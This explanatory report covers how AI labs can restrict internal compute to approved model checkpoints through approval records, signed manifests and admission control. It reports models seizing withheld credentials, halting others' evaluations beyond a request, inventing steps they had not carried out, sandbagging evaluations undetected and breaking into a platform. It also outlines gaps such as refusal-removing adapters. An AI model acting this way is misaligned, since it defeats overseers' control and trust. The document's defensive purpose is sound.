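# Restricting an AI lab's own computers to approved model checkpoints

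## What an unapproved run is, and who might start one

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind save thousands of versions of their models during training and testing, and release only a handful. The rest stay in the labs' own storage, near the hardware that can run them. A lab that restricts its computers to approved versions lets a saved model run only if someone with authority has approved that particular use. Most of the tools for this, such as signatures, access rights, job queues and logs, come from ordinary computer security. Model files are less ordinary things to protect, because the same files can be studied in one job and used to do highly skilled work in the next.

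*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for taking precautions even with models that no customer can reach. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and points out that this comes before any release, sometimes long before. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. During those months, the model may already be doing real work while its testing and safeguards are incomplete. The company is also under less pressure to finish the safeguards, because an unsafe product can lose it customers and damage its reputation, whereas an unsafe internal tool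 mostly does not, and safeguards often make a model less capable.

Stix and colleagues admitted that parts of this were speculative because there was little public information. Later reporting has made it less speculative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described staff at both companies who think some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart by the evaluation group METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. Anthropic's best model was evidently not available to the public, though it is hard to say what a five-point lead means in practice.

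### How a job reaches the hardware

A large AI model is a set of files full of numbers, called weights. Training software produces the weights by having the model make predictions about vast amounts of data, measuring the errors and adjusting every number slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. At intervals it saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy the work. Some checkpoints also contain the data that training needs to resume, which makes them several times larger. Inference, unlike training, holds the weights fixed and uses them to compute an answer to a question. Anyone who can read the weights and has enough hardware can run inference.

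Staff can also derive new checkpoints from an existing one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of data), merging it with another, compressing it, or distilling it, which means training a second model to imitate its outputs. Each derived checkpoint has different weights from the original and may behave differently.

Running a large model takes up a much less noticeable share of a lab's machines than training one. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes in total. If an accelerator, the specialised chip that does the arithmetic, has 192 gigabytes of memory, eleven of them could hold the weights and sixteen would leave memory for the computation. Those sixteen would be 0.016 percent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators.

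A researcher who wants to try last night's checkpoint on some programming problems submits a job, a request that names a program, a number of accelerators and, usually, where the checkpoint is stored. The request goes to the control plane, the software that decides what runs on a cluster and enforces its rules. The control plane identifies the researcher, checks whether their team has any hardware allowance left, and queues the job. When enough accelerators are free, it assigns machines, which start the program. The program reads the weights from storage across the internal network, using the job's access rights, and copies them into the memory of the accelerators, which then run the model. An agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, submits jobs the same way.

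In an ordinary cluster, nothing on this path compares the weights with a list of approved ones, so a lab that wants that check has to add it. The control plane checks names and counts accelerators, and the storage system checks whether an account may open a file. Once the program starts, it can also read weights from a location other than the one in the request.

### Four kinds of unapproved run

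An unapproved run is any training or inference job that uses a checkpoint in a way no current approval record covers. The lab has an approval record for each checkpoint it permits, stating who may run it, for what purpose, with which safeguards and until when. The lab keeps these records in a checkpoint registry, the authoritative list of its checkpoints. Unapproved runs can happen in four ways, which call for different controls.

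In the simplest case, nobody approved the checkpoint. It may be an untested snapshot from the middle of training or a fine-tuned variant. The variants are more troublesome. Stix and colleagues mention that some organisations seem to let staff fine-tune base models freely and that the results are hard to track, so a colleague may reuse one without knowing what went into it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal models change almost continuously because no customer is asking for a stable version. A registry built around a few big releases would miss nearly all of these versions.

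A run can also be unapproved when the checkpoint itself is approved, because the wrong team runs it or the right team runs it for the wrong purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to impose a waiting period during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The period would be 60 to 90 days at first, according to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Under such a rule, an engineer could use a model on its eighth day to draft a customer contract, then break the rule an hour later by asking it to improve the next model's training code. A list of permitted files or people cannot distinguish these two uses, because the weights, the person and the machines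 are the same in both.

Patel would go further and forbid a lab to build a successor with any model that the public has not had for at least 90 days. The argument is that monitoring too weak to catch a stranger misusing the model is also too weak to catch the model tampering with its successor. Kwon and Casper set out the labs' reply that a company can accept more risk internally because the users are known employees and it controls the surroundings. That is a reasonable reply about misuse by strangers, but it does little to address the model's own conduct, which is what Patel is mostly worried about. A model's fitness for one use therefore tells you rather little about its fitness for another, in either direction, so the approval record has to deal with each use separately.

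A run can also lack safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the weights. Labs train released models to refuse harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which Kwon and Casper say are in frequent internal use for research. A helpful-only version has its own weights, so the registry can list it as a separate checkpoint. Other safeguards are software around the weights, such as filters that screen questions and answers, monitors that read what an agent is doing, and limits on which tools it can reach. The same weights run equally well without this software, so a check on the weights alone would not detect that it was missing. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite the standing instructions a model receives, or connect it to new tools, without changing the weights.

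A run without safeguards can still be an approved one, since a lab can have good reasons to measure a model at full strength. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The approval record should specify whether a job may run without safeguards, and in what environment.

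The remaining case is a copy running where the registry can't track it. A team may have put a duplicate in its own storage to save time, or an older cluster's control plane may not check the registry at all. Even if the copy is byte-for-byte identical to an approved checkpoint, it is a problem because nobody can tell who is using it, and it keeps working after the lab withdraws approval.

### Why stopping theft is a different task

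Redwood Research works on keeping control of AI models that may not be trustworthy. Its post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the related term "rogue deployment" for a deployment in which the developer's safety measures are absent. Unlike "unapproved run", this term does not cover the wrong team using a fully monitored model, but it does cover someone running stolen weights on hardware outside the lab.

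The post distinguishes theft of the weights from a run inside the lab's own data centre, and the two call for different controls. Moving two terabytes out of a building is a large and unusual transfer, which a limit on outgoing data can catch. That limit doesn't stop an internal run, in which the weights travel only from storage to an accelerator, as they do in every legitimate job. Only the answers leave, and a million words of English come to about six megabytes, some 300,000 times less than the model. Redwood Research observes that intruders who could not get the weights out might instead run the model inside the data centre and use it remotely, which would give them most of what they would have gained from theft.

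The lab knows where its data centre is and can, at great expense, switch the whole thing off, which it cannot do to a thief's machines. So internal runs may be harder to prevent than theft but easier to end. Redwood Research guesses that internal runs are the bigger problem, mostly because simple measures against theft look promising. That guess depends on whether the agents doing research inside a lab need to read weights directly. If they never do, much of the danger goes away, and each lab can find out how much direct access its own work requires.

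Size is a poor guide to how serious a run is. The post describes hypothetical cases ranging from a program that uses part of a 100-hour accelerator budget granted for a fine-tuning job to one that controls most of a data centre unnoticed. Even ten accelerators for an hour would let a model take thousands of unmonitored steps, which it could use to look for a longer-lasting foothold.

### Outsiders, insiders and agents

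The people and programs that might start such a run differ mainly in what they have on the first day.

An outsider usually begins with stolen credentials, which give them the rights of one employee or automated account but little knowledge of how the lab's systems are arranged. They have to learn the layout without being noticed, and they lose their access if the lab cancels the credentials in time. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible attackers, and say they might want to run hidden jobs on a lab's infrastructure, but leave the subject outside the scope of their primer.

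Insiders have legitimate accounts, know where things are, and are expected by their colleagues to submit jobs. Their access varies widely. A product manager may only be able to talk to a model, whereas a researcher can typically submit jobs and read at least some checkpoints. A cluster administrator has full rights over the control plane and can change its rules, so a control that exists only as one of those rules does not bind that person. The motives Redwood Research lists include personal gain, fanaticism, laziness, incompetence, and senior managers' desire for an advantage in a power struggle. How often each occurs is guesswork because, as Kwon and Casper stress, nobody outside a lab can reliably tell what it runs internally. Impatient researchers very likely outnumber spies by a wide margin, though, and a slow or awkward control will make more researchers impatient.

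An agent starts with whatever rights somebody granted it for a task, and these can be broad. Kwon and Casper mention rights to read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues warn that, unless the lab sets boundaries in advance, an agent might have permission to read or change its own weights, or the mechanisms meant to oversee it. They had no public evidence about what labs actually allowed. The worst case is an agent that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Like a careless employee, an agent can also start an unapproved run because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Many copies can work at once and through the night, and if they act under an employee's account, the logs will attribute their actions to the employee.

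Redwood Research suggests that a lab well defended against rogue insiders and outside attackers might also be mostly safe from scheming agents of roughly human ability. This is useful because it lets a lab design its defenses around the access rights an attacker starts with instead of the attacker's motives, which the lab cannot observe. Insider and outsider threats can also combine. A spy on the staff would probably cooperate with outside attackers, and an outsider who steals an administrator's credentials starts with an administrator's rights.

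### The chain of controls

The defence consists of six controls, most of which apply at some point on the path of a job. The lab first approves a checkpoint for stated people, purposes and safeguards. It then computes and signs a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, so that it can identify the checkpoint by its contents rather than its file name. When someone submits a job, admission control, an automatic check in the control plane, admits or refuses it before any machine starts work. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and unlocks them only for a job that the approval record covers. This matters most when a program tries to read something other than what its request named, or when a cluster never consulted the registry. The lab also monitors its accelerators for runs that got past the other controls. Finally, it withdraws a checkpoint when the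 approval expires or the model turns out to be worse than its tests suggested. To do this, it stops the jobs using the checkpoint, cuts off access to the remaining copies and tracks down anything that staff or agents have derived from it.

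## Approving a checkpoint and giving it an identity that can be checked

An approval restricts what runs only if software can later check a job against it, so the lab needs a record with fixed entries. A manager's message telling a team to go ahead with the new model is too vague, because it leaves unclear which of several thousand checkpoints is approved and whether the model may have tools and an internet connection. The lab also needs a way to recognise the checkpoint without relying on its file name, since anyone who can write to storage can rename a file.

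### What the record contains

An approval record for an internal coding assistant might look like this.

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Digest of the signed file list for one saved step of a named training run |
| Origin | The parent checkpoint and the training job that produced this one |
| Who may run it | The developer-tools team, and coding agents under that team's accounts |
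| Purpose | Writing and reviewing product code, but no work on later models |
| Safeguards | Live monitoring of every tool call, no internet access |
| Evidence | Test results, the exact version tested, and what the tests left out |
| Expiry | 14 days after signing |
| Grounds for early withdrawal | Any attempt to get around an access restriction |
| Signatures | The head of testing, and a security officer from outside the team |

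The purpose is the hardest entry to enforce, because the lab has to translate it into rules that the control plane can check. In the example, the lab could implement the ban on work on later models by blocking jobs under this approval from the storage that holds training code. An engineer could still paste training code into a question, so the lab also has to monitor for this.

The evidence entry names the version that testers examined because staff may end up using a different one. People in a hurry can easily skip the list of what the tests left out, but it will be the most useful part of the record if the model later does something unexpected.

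The team that wants the model can fill in the record but should not approve it. The people who ran the tests sign for the results, and someone who is not responsible for the team's deadlines signs for the decision. This is multi-party authorization, a rule that one person's request takes effect only after someone else approves it. Changes to a record need the same approval, or a person could obtain a narrow approval and later widen it. Cluster administrators should not hold the signing keys, since they can already change the rules that enforce the record. Agents can draft records and run tests, but an agent's signature should not count, especially on a checkpoint of the model the agent runs on.

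General guidance on AI security offers little help with approving or identifying checkpoints. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls for the access, storage and encryption of model weights at deployment, but none of them requires anyone to approve a particular checkpoint.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI let staff use a new model

Two system cards from 2026 describe a review that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. A system card is a lab's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests.

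Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at hacking to release generally, describes a new review before internal use. Previously, staff got a new snapshot as soon as the company judged it ready from tests run during training, and they could connect it to coding agents immediately. Anthropic kept the first deployable version of Mythos Preview out of agentic tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team combined the findings into one recommendation, which research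 leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the card.

The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to steal anything even under pressure. They also found it was better than its predecessor at completing side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. They recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In several cases, the model got hold of credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. In another, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation, and it took down all similar evaluations for every user.

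Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviour. Its automated tester could not easily imitate very long working sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and the 24-hour limit led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. Rare behaviour is also statistically hard to catch. Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 responses would miss the behaviour about 90 percent of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, even if the test resembled real work perfectly.

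Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and says it will repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots. That seems right, as long as people treat a pass only as permission to begin monitored use. It is less clear that research leadership should make the final decision, since researchers are among the people who most want the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model that the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards even when only staff were using Astra. The company introduced alignment evaluations that must be completed before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before Astra models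 became more widely available to staff as coding agents. It encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them, and monitored all tool-using inference with a system that alerts people who can stop a job. It also paused workloads that did not comply until staff had fixed them, so some Astra jobs were evidently already running when the new rules took effect.

OpenAI's account of internal deployment is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't specify a pass mark for the evaluations, the length of the restricted period, or who makes the decision. The safeguards apply to "all tool-using inference", so it is unclear what applies to a job that only produces text. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. In ordinary tests it stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did, and the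 company had no evidence that it was cheating to pass the evaluations. But a review that relies on test results is weaker when the model can fake them, and the evidence entry in the approval record should mention this.

OpenAI had already learned in another case that an approval can turn out to be wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model's work had led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During this internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI says it built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring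 whole sequences of actions before giving staff limited access again.

At both companies, monitored use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. This is a good argument for approving a model in stages, starting with an approval that covers few users and expires soon, so that the lab has to review what happened before extending permission.

### The early GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India

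A review is effective only if teams cannot deploy a model without it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its deployment in other products.

In 2022 Microsoft nevertheless began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, as Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said the board had not approved the test, learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared he confirmed that Bing had run a small test with "an early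 version of the model which eventually became GPT-4". The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

This test reached members of the public, so it was a worse lapse than most internal runs, but the same thing can happen inside a lab. The board had the authority to refuse, yet the test went ahead without its decision. A company that logs the digest of every model it serves can look up what Bing was running in India in a given week. Microsoft's spokesman, a year and a half later, needed "more research" to find out whether the model came from OpenAI at all. Such a log might have prevented the mistaken denial, though the denial may have had other causes that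 outsiders cannot see. The later approval is also a reason to give every record a date that nobody can alter, so that a lab cannot present a late approval as one given in advance.

### One checkpoint, a family or a purpose

Approving each checkpoint separately means that the evidence and the permission apply to the same weights. The early Mythos Preview models had the same name as the final one but behaved much worse. Anthropic changed the training several times because of the incidents, so a test result from February was a poor description of the model in April.

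A later model in the same family can also fail where an earlier one passed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and reporting accurately on its own work. An approval for "Astra models" would have covered both. The cancellation concerned release to customers, so staff use of GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate decision that needs its own record.

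Approving a whole family of models at once is much quicker, and it suits restrictions better than permissions. OpenAI applied its internal safeguards to all Astra-based models, so a variant fine-tuned that morning would come under the monitoring rule without a new decision. Staff lose some time if a restriction covers too many models, but an overly broad permission may let an untested model run with access to company systems.

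A lab can also approve a purpose, such as summarising public documents without tools, and let staff choose the model. This is reasonable when the purpose limits the damage that any model could do, but it works badly for coding agents, where the damage depends on what the model does with its access. Anthropic's 24-hour block combined a checkpoint with a purpose, since testers could use the new model while agentic use remained closed to everyone else. That combination is probably the best basis for permissions in general. The model family then sets the minimum safeguards, and each approval record allows one checkpoint for one purpose.

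### Models that act before anyone can review them

Reinforcement learning does not fit this scheme. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts come from recent weights, often with tools attached, and every adjustment creates a new version that soon starts acting, before anyone can review it. Many of these versions exist only in accelerator memory, never as files, so their digests can't be computed in the usual way.

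Approving the training job is the practical solution. The approval record specifies the starting checkpoint, the training code, the environments in which the model may act, the monitoring, and the findings that would stop the run. Every version the job produces may act only in those environments. Using a checkpoint outside the run requires a new approval.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits this approach. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During the pause, it hardened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold,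 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring training and evaluations as well as internal use, according to WebIndia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). However, monitoring during training is a limited basis for later approvals. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training, it saw behaviour loosely similar to the later incidents but could not tell from it how the model would act in real use.

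Derived checkpoints need different rules depending on how staff made them. Fine-tuning and merging can change behaviour unpredictably, so the result should start with no permissions, whatever its parent was allowed to do. Compression usually changes behaviour less. If the compression program always gives the same output for the same input, the lab can run it again on separate machines and compare digests to confirm that the file is a compressed copy of the approved parent. A short set of repeat tests may then be enough. A distilled model is easier to lose track of because it contains none of its parent's weights. When the training job starts, somebody has to record which model it is learning from, because the parent will be hard to identify from the files later.

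Small sets of extra weights, usually called adapters, can be combined with a base model when it runs. This leaves the approved files untouched, so the base model's digest still matches. One table of weights in a large model might have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers. A common type of adapter represents the change to this table as the product of two thin tables, each 16,384 by 16. Together they hold 524,288 numbers, about 0.2 percent of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a two-terabyte model would take up about four gigabytes, and it could be enough to remove the model's refusals. The lab therefore has to approve the base and the adapter as a pair, and treat every other pairing as new. With 20 adapters there are 20 pairs. Letting staff load any two adapters at once would add another 190 combinations, so most labs would do better to forbid it by default.

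A helpful-only version of a model, with the refusals removed, needs a narrow approval that limits its use to named tests, a few named people and an isolated environment, and that expires within days. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in its analyses of severe risks. The difficulty is that such a version remains useful for other work after the tests end.

Anthropic also tested a version of the model that it had "steered" to suppress its awareness of being tested. Steering changes the computation while the model runs and can leave the files unchanged, so the approval record also has to specify any steering.

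### From a folder of files to a signed identity

A checkpoint of a large model is typically a folder of many files. The training software splits the weights into pieces called shards. The folder also holds a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes.

The lab first computes a digest of each file so that it can identify the folder by its contents. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A digest identifies exact bytes rather than a model, so saving the same weights in another format or in shards of another size changes the digests without changing the model's behaviour. A list of forbidden digests would therefore miss a re-saved copy of a forbidden model. A list of permitted digests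 is safer because software can refuse any file whose digest is not on it.

The lab next writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest, as in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It is designed to treat weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit, which matters because a changed tokenizer or configuration can alter what the model does even if the weights stay the same. The lab can also list an adapter and its base model in one manifest. It then computes a digest of the manifest and enters it in the approval record as a short name for the whole package.

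The lab then signs the manifest. Signing software uses the manifest and a private key to compute a signature, a short value that anyone with the matching public key can check. If one byte of a shard changes, the shard's digest no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to fit makes the signature invalid. OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights.

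Free software for signing models already exists. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from staff at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer that works with models of any format and size. It accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, an open-source system that links a signature to the account a person or program logs in with. The package page for *model-signing 1.1.1* also lists support for keys held in dedicated hardware. These are a sensible choice for a lab because an intruder who takes over the signing machine cannot simply copy the key. Sigstore's public service records signatures in a public log, so a lab that does not want to reveal its unreleased models would have to run a private version or use its own keys.

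In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying a model states whose signature they expect. Without that, a model signed by any employee with an account could pass the check, so the lab has to fix the list of acceptable signers in advance. Sigstore's *Releases* also lists an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but absent from the manifest. This is convenient when the folder contains stray notes, but it would also let the folder pass with an unsigned adapter beside the approved weights, so a lab should turn the option off wherever the check decides whether a model may run.

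A signed manifest does not record where the weights came from, so the lab also needs a provenance record that lists the parent checkpoint or checkpoints, the training job, the version of the code and the data. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs stored model files without covering the origin of the training data, and that two common formats for documenting a model's ancestry have no cryptographic verification. Someone could enter the wrong parent in either format, by mistake or deliberately, and the record would look as valid as a correct one.

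SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for making such records harder to falsify. It was written for ordinary software, but its three build levels carry over to training fairly well. At the first level, a provenance record exists. At the second, the platform that ran the job produces and signs the record, so the lab does not have to rely on the researcher's account. At the third, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of the job's own code. Labs should aim for the third level because researchers and agents write that code, and an agent could otherwise forge the provenance of its own fine-tuned variant. A suspicious user can often rebuild a program and compare the result, but repeating a three-month training run is too expensive and would probably not give identical weights, so a training record can be trusted only as far as the platform that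 signed it.

Finally, the lab enters the manifest, the provenance record and every approval in a tamper-evident log. In the simplest design, each entry includes a digest of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later digest. Anyone who has kept a recent digest somewhere else can detect the change. A more elaborate design arranges the digests in a tree, which makes it quick to prove that a particular entry is present. For a log with 4,320 entries, the proof takes at most 13 digests, or 416 bytes. An administrator could still delete the log, so the lab has to keep copies of the latest digest where the cluster's administrators have no control. Nobody can then insert a backdated approval without leaving evidence.

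### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the manifest, and matching digests show that the files have not changed since. Neither shows whether the model is safe or suitable for a given job. The early Mythos Preview snapshot that shut down other people's evaluations could have had a valid signature. An old checkpoint with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the software has to check the current approval record as well.

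If a lab uses one signature for everything, people are likely to confuse a checkpoint's origin with its approval. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that puts it into production, and the two vouch for different things. The training platform should automatically sign each checkpoint when saving it, to certify its origin. The people responsible for an approval should sign the approval record with different keys. A job then needs both signatures, and an engineer can check whether a "signed" checkpoint has been approved or only came from the lab.

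### The cost for a 90-day training run

Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes as before, and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 90 days. That makes 48 checkpoints a day and 4,320 in total.

A single stream that reads and hashes two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes to process a two-terabyte checkpoint, which is fast enough to keep pace with the run. With 64 parallel streams, it takes 16 seconds if the storage can supply 128 gigabytes per second. If each checkpoint also contains the data needed to resume training and totals ten terabytes, one stream takes 83 minutes and falls behind, while 64 streams take 78 seconds. The lab can avoid most of the extra reading by computing the digests as it writes the files.

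If each shard is four gigabytes, a manifest for the weights has about 500 entries and might take up 50 kilobytes. All 4,320 manifests would take up about 216 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of one checkpoint, so storage space is not a good reason to leave any saved checkpoint out of the registry.

Reviewing every checkpoint for 24 hours, one after another, would take almost 12 years. If the lab reviewed one a week, it would carry out about 13 reviews during the run, leaving more than 4,300 checkpoints with an identity but no review. Those checkpoints could have a standing approval limited to restarting the run after a crash and going through automated tests in an isolated environment.

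A researcher who wants to try last night's checkpoint on some programming problems could either use the latest reviewed checkpoint, which may be a week old, or request a narrow approval to run the new one for one day, on a few accelerators and without tools. The lab should be able to grant that request within minutes, so that nobody is tempted to bypass the registry.

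## Refusing to start jobs that use unapproved checkpoints

The control plane is the natural place to compare a job with its approval record, because nearly every job passes through it before reaching an accelerator. Kubernetes, free software for running jobs across many machines, is a good example because its checks are public and OpenAI, among many others, uses it in its research environment.

### From request to running job

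People and programs send instructions to a Kubernetes cluster through its API server, which handles each request in a fixed order, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The first step is authentication, in which the server uses a certificate, password or token to identify the person or automated account that sent the request. The next is authorization, in which it checks whether that account may take this kind of action, such as creating jobs in a particular team's part of the cluster. Neither step examines what the job contains, so a researcher who may start jobs passes both regardless of which model the job will run.

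Admission control is the first step that can read the contents of the request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it has two phases. Rules in the first phase may modify the request, for example by filling in a default processor allowance. Rules in the second phase can only accept or reject the result. The order matters because otherwise a rule could change the checkpoint after another rule had checked it.

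Authorization and admission control also combine their rules differently. A request is authorized if any one module allows it, but admission control rejects a request if any one rule rejects it. A lab can therefore add a checkpoint rule without rewriting its existing rules, and no other rule can override a rejection.

Once every rule has accepted the job, the server writes it to the cluster's database and the scheduler looks for machines with enough free accelerators. A large model needs several machines at once, and Kubernetes (2026) has a beta feature that starts all of a job's programs together or none of them. A job can wait in the queue for hours or days, and its approval may expire before it starts. The lab therefore has to check the approval again at the start of the job.

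A standard Kubernetes installation doesn't check where a program came from. Programs arrive as container images, which package a program with the other software it needs. Kubernetes downloads and runs whatever image is at the address it is given, even if someone has swapped the contents, as Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* points out. Block, a payments company, wrote its own addition to Kubernetes that verifies image signatures before admitting a job. Google had built a similar system years earlier and at a much larger scale.

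### Binary Authorization for Borg

Borg, the software that runs Google's internal clusters, launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) decides which programs may run on those clusters. Google (2019) presented BAB as a protection against insiders and against outsiders who use an employee's stolen credentials.

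Every Borg job runs under a service identity, an automated account that determines which data and services the job can reach. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the team responsible for a service writes a policy for its identity, and how changes to that policy go through code review. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to human-readable source code in the company's main repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it. The job's startup settings, including command-line options, must go through the same review.

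When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller uses BAB to check whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller starts the job and gives it a certificate, which the job uses to prove its identity to other Google services. The check applies even to staff who are otherwise authorized to deploy the service. AI labs have more reason to copy this link between admission and credentials than any other part of BAB, because a job that never passed the check lacks the certificate it would need to reach sensitive data.

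At least once a day, BAB compares running jobs with the current policies. This catches jobs that no longer comply because a policy changed, and jobs that someone started under emergency procedures. BAB then notifies the jobs' owners, who deal with the problem. That is sensible for a service with millions of users, but it is too slow for an unapproved model. If a lab discovers a job on 16 accelerators after 24 hours, the job has used 384 accelerator-hours. A lab should run this check every few minutes and, for its most capable models, automatically stop any job that fails it.

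Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google first ran its rules in an audit-only or "dry-run" mode, in which the software logs the jobs it would have refused but lets them run. This exposed problems such as outdated software without disrupting anything, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the rules after only a brief period of monitoring to make sure they are correct.

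An AI lab could refuse to start jobs that use unapproved checkpoints on its new clusters, and use audit-only mode on its old ones, where these jobs would still run but be logged and trigger a warning. Audit-only mode would need a fixed end date, because otherwise people will get used to ignoring the warnings. A few weeks of audit logs would also give the lab a list of the checkpoints its staff use before it writes the final rules.

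Services without access to sensitive data can have looser BAB policies or, in some cases, turn BAB off, and a few services opt out of the check at the start with a justification. Google Cloud lists "iterative development of machine learning code" as work that is poorly suited to human review before each run, so Google uses other controls there. BAB shows that a company can check production software at very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that the same approach works on a research cluster, because much of an AI lab's daily work falls under that machine learning exception. Google's accounts don't include figures for how often BAB refuses a job or how often staff override it.

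### An approved program can load an unapproved model

BAB was built to check programs, but weights usually reach the accelerators as data that a program reads after it starts. A model server, the program that loads weights and uses them to answer requests, can run any checkpoint with a compatible structure. Its digest is the same whether it loads the approved checkpoint or an untested one, so a rule that checks only the program would accept both jobs.

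Reviewing a job's settings narrows this gap a little. If the checkpoint's location is one of those settings, then under BAB's default policy nobody can change it alone. But the files stored at that location can change without any change to the setting. Research programs also often choose a checkpoint while running, for instance when they test every snapshot from a training run in turn.

Kubernetes has the same gap. Its built-in image check covers images that a job runs as programs but not images that it mounts as data, which is where a lab might put the weights. The DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) argues more broadly that engineers sign and verify container images but almost never AI models, and that clusters accept whatever weights they receive without checking them. RAND recommends verifying the digests and signatures of weights and keeping a central inventory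 of production models. These steps are useful, but a mismatch stops a job only if a system that the job must pass through acts on it.

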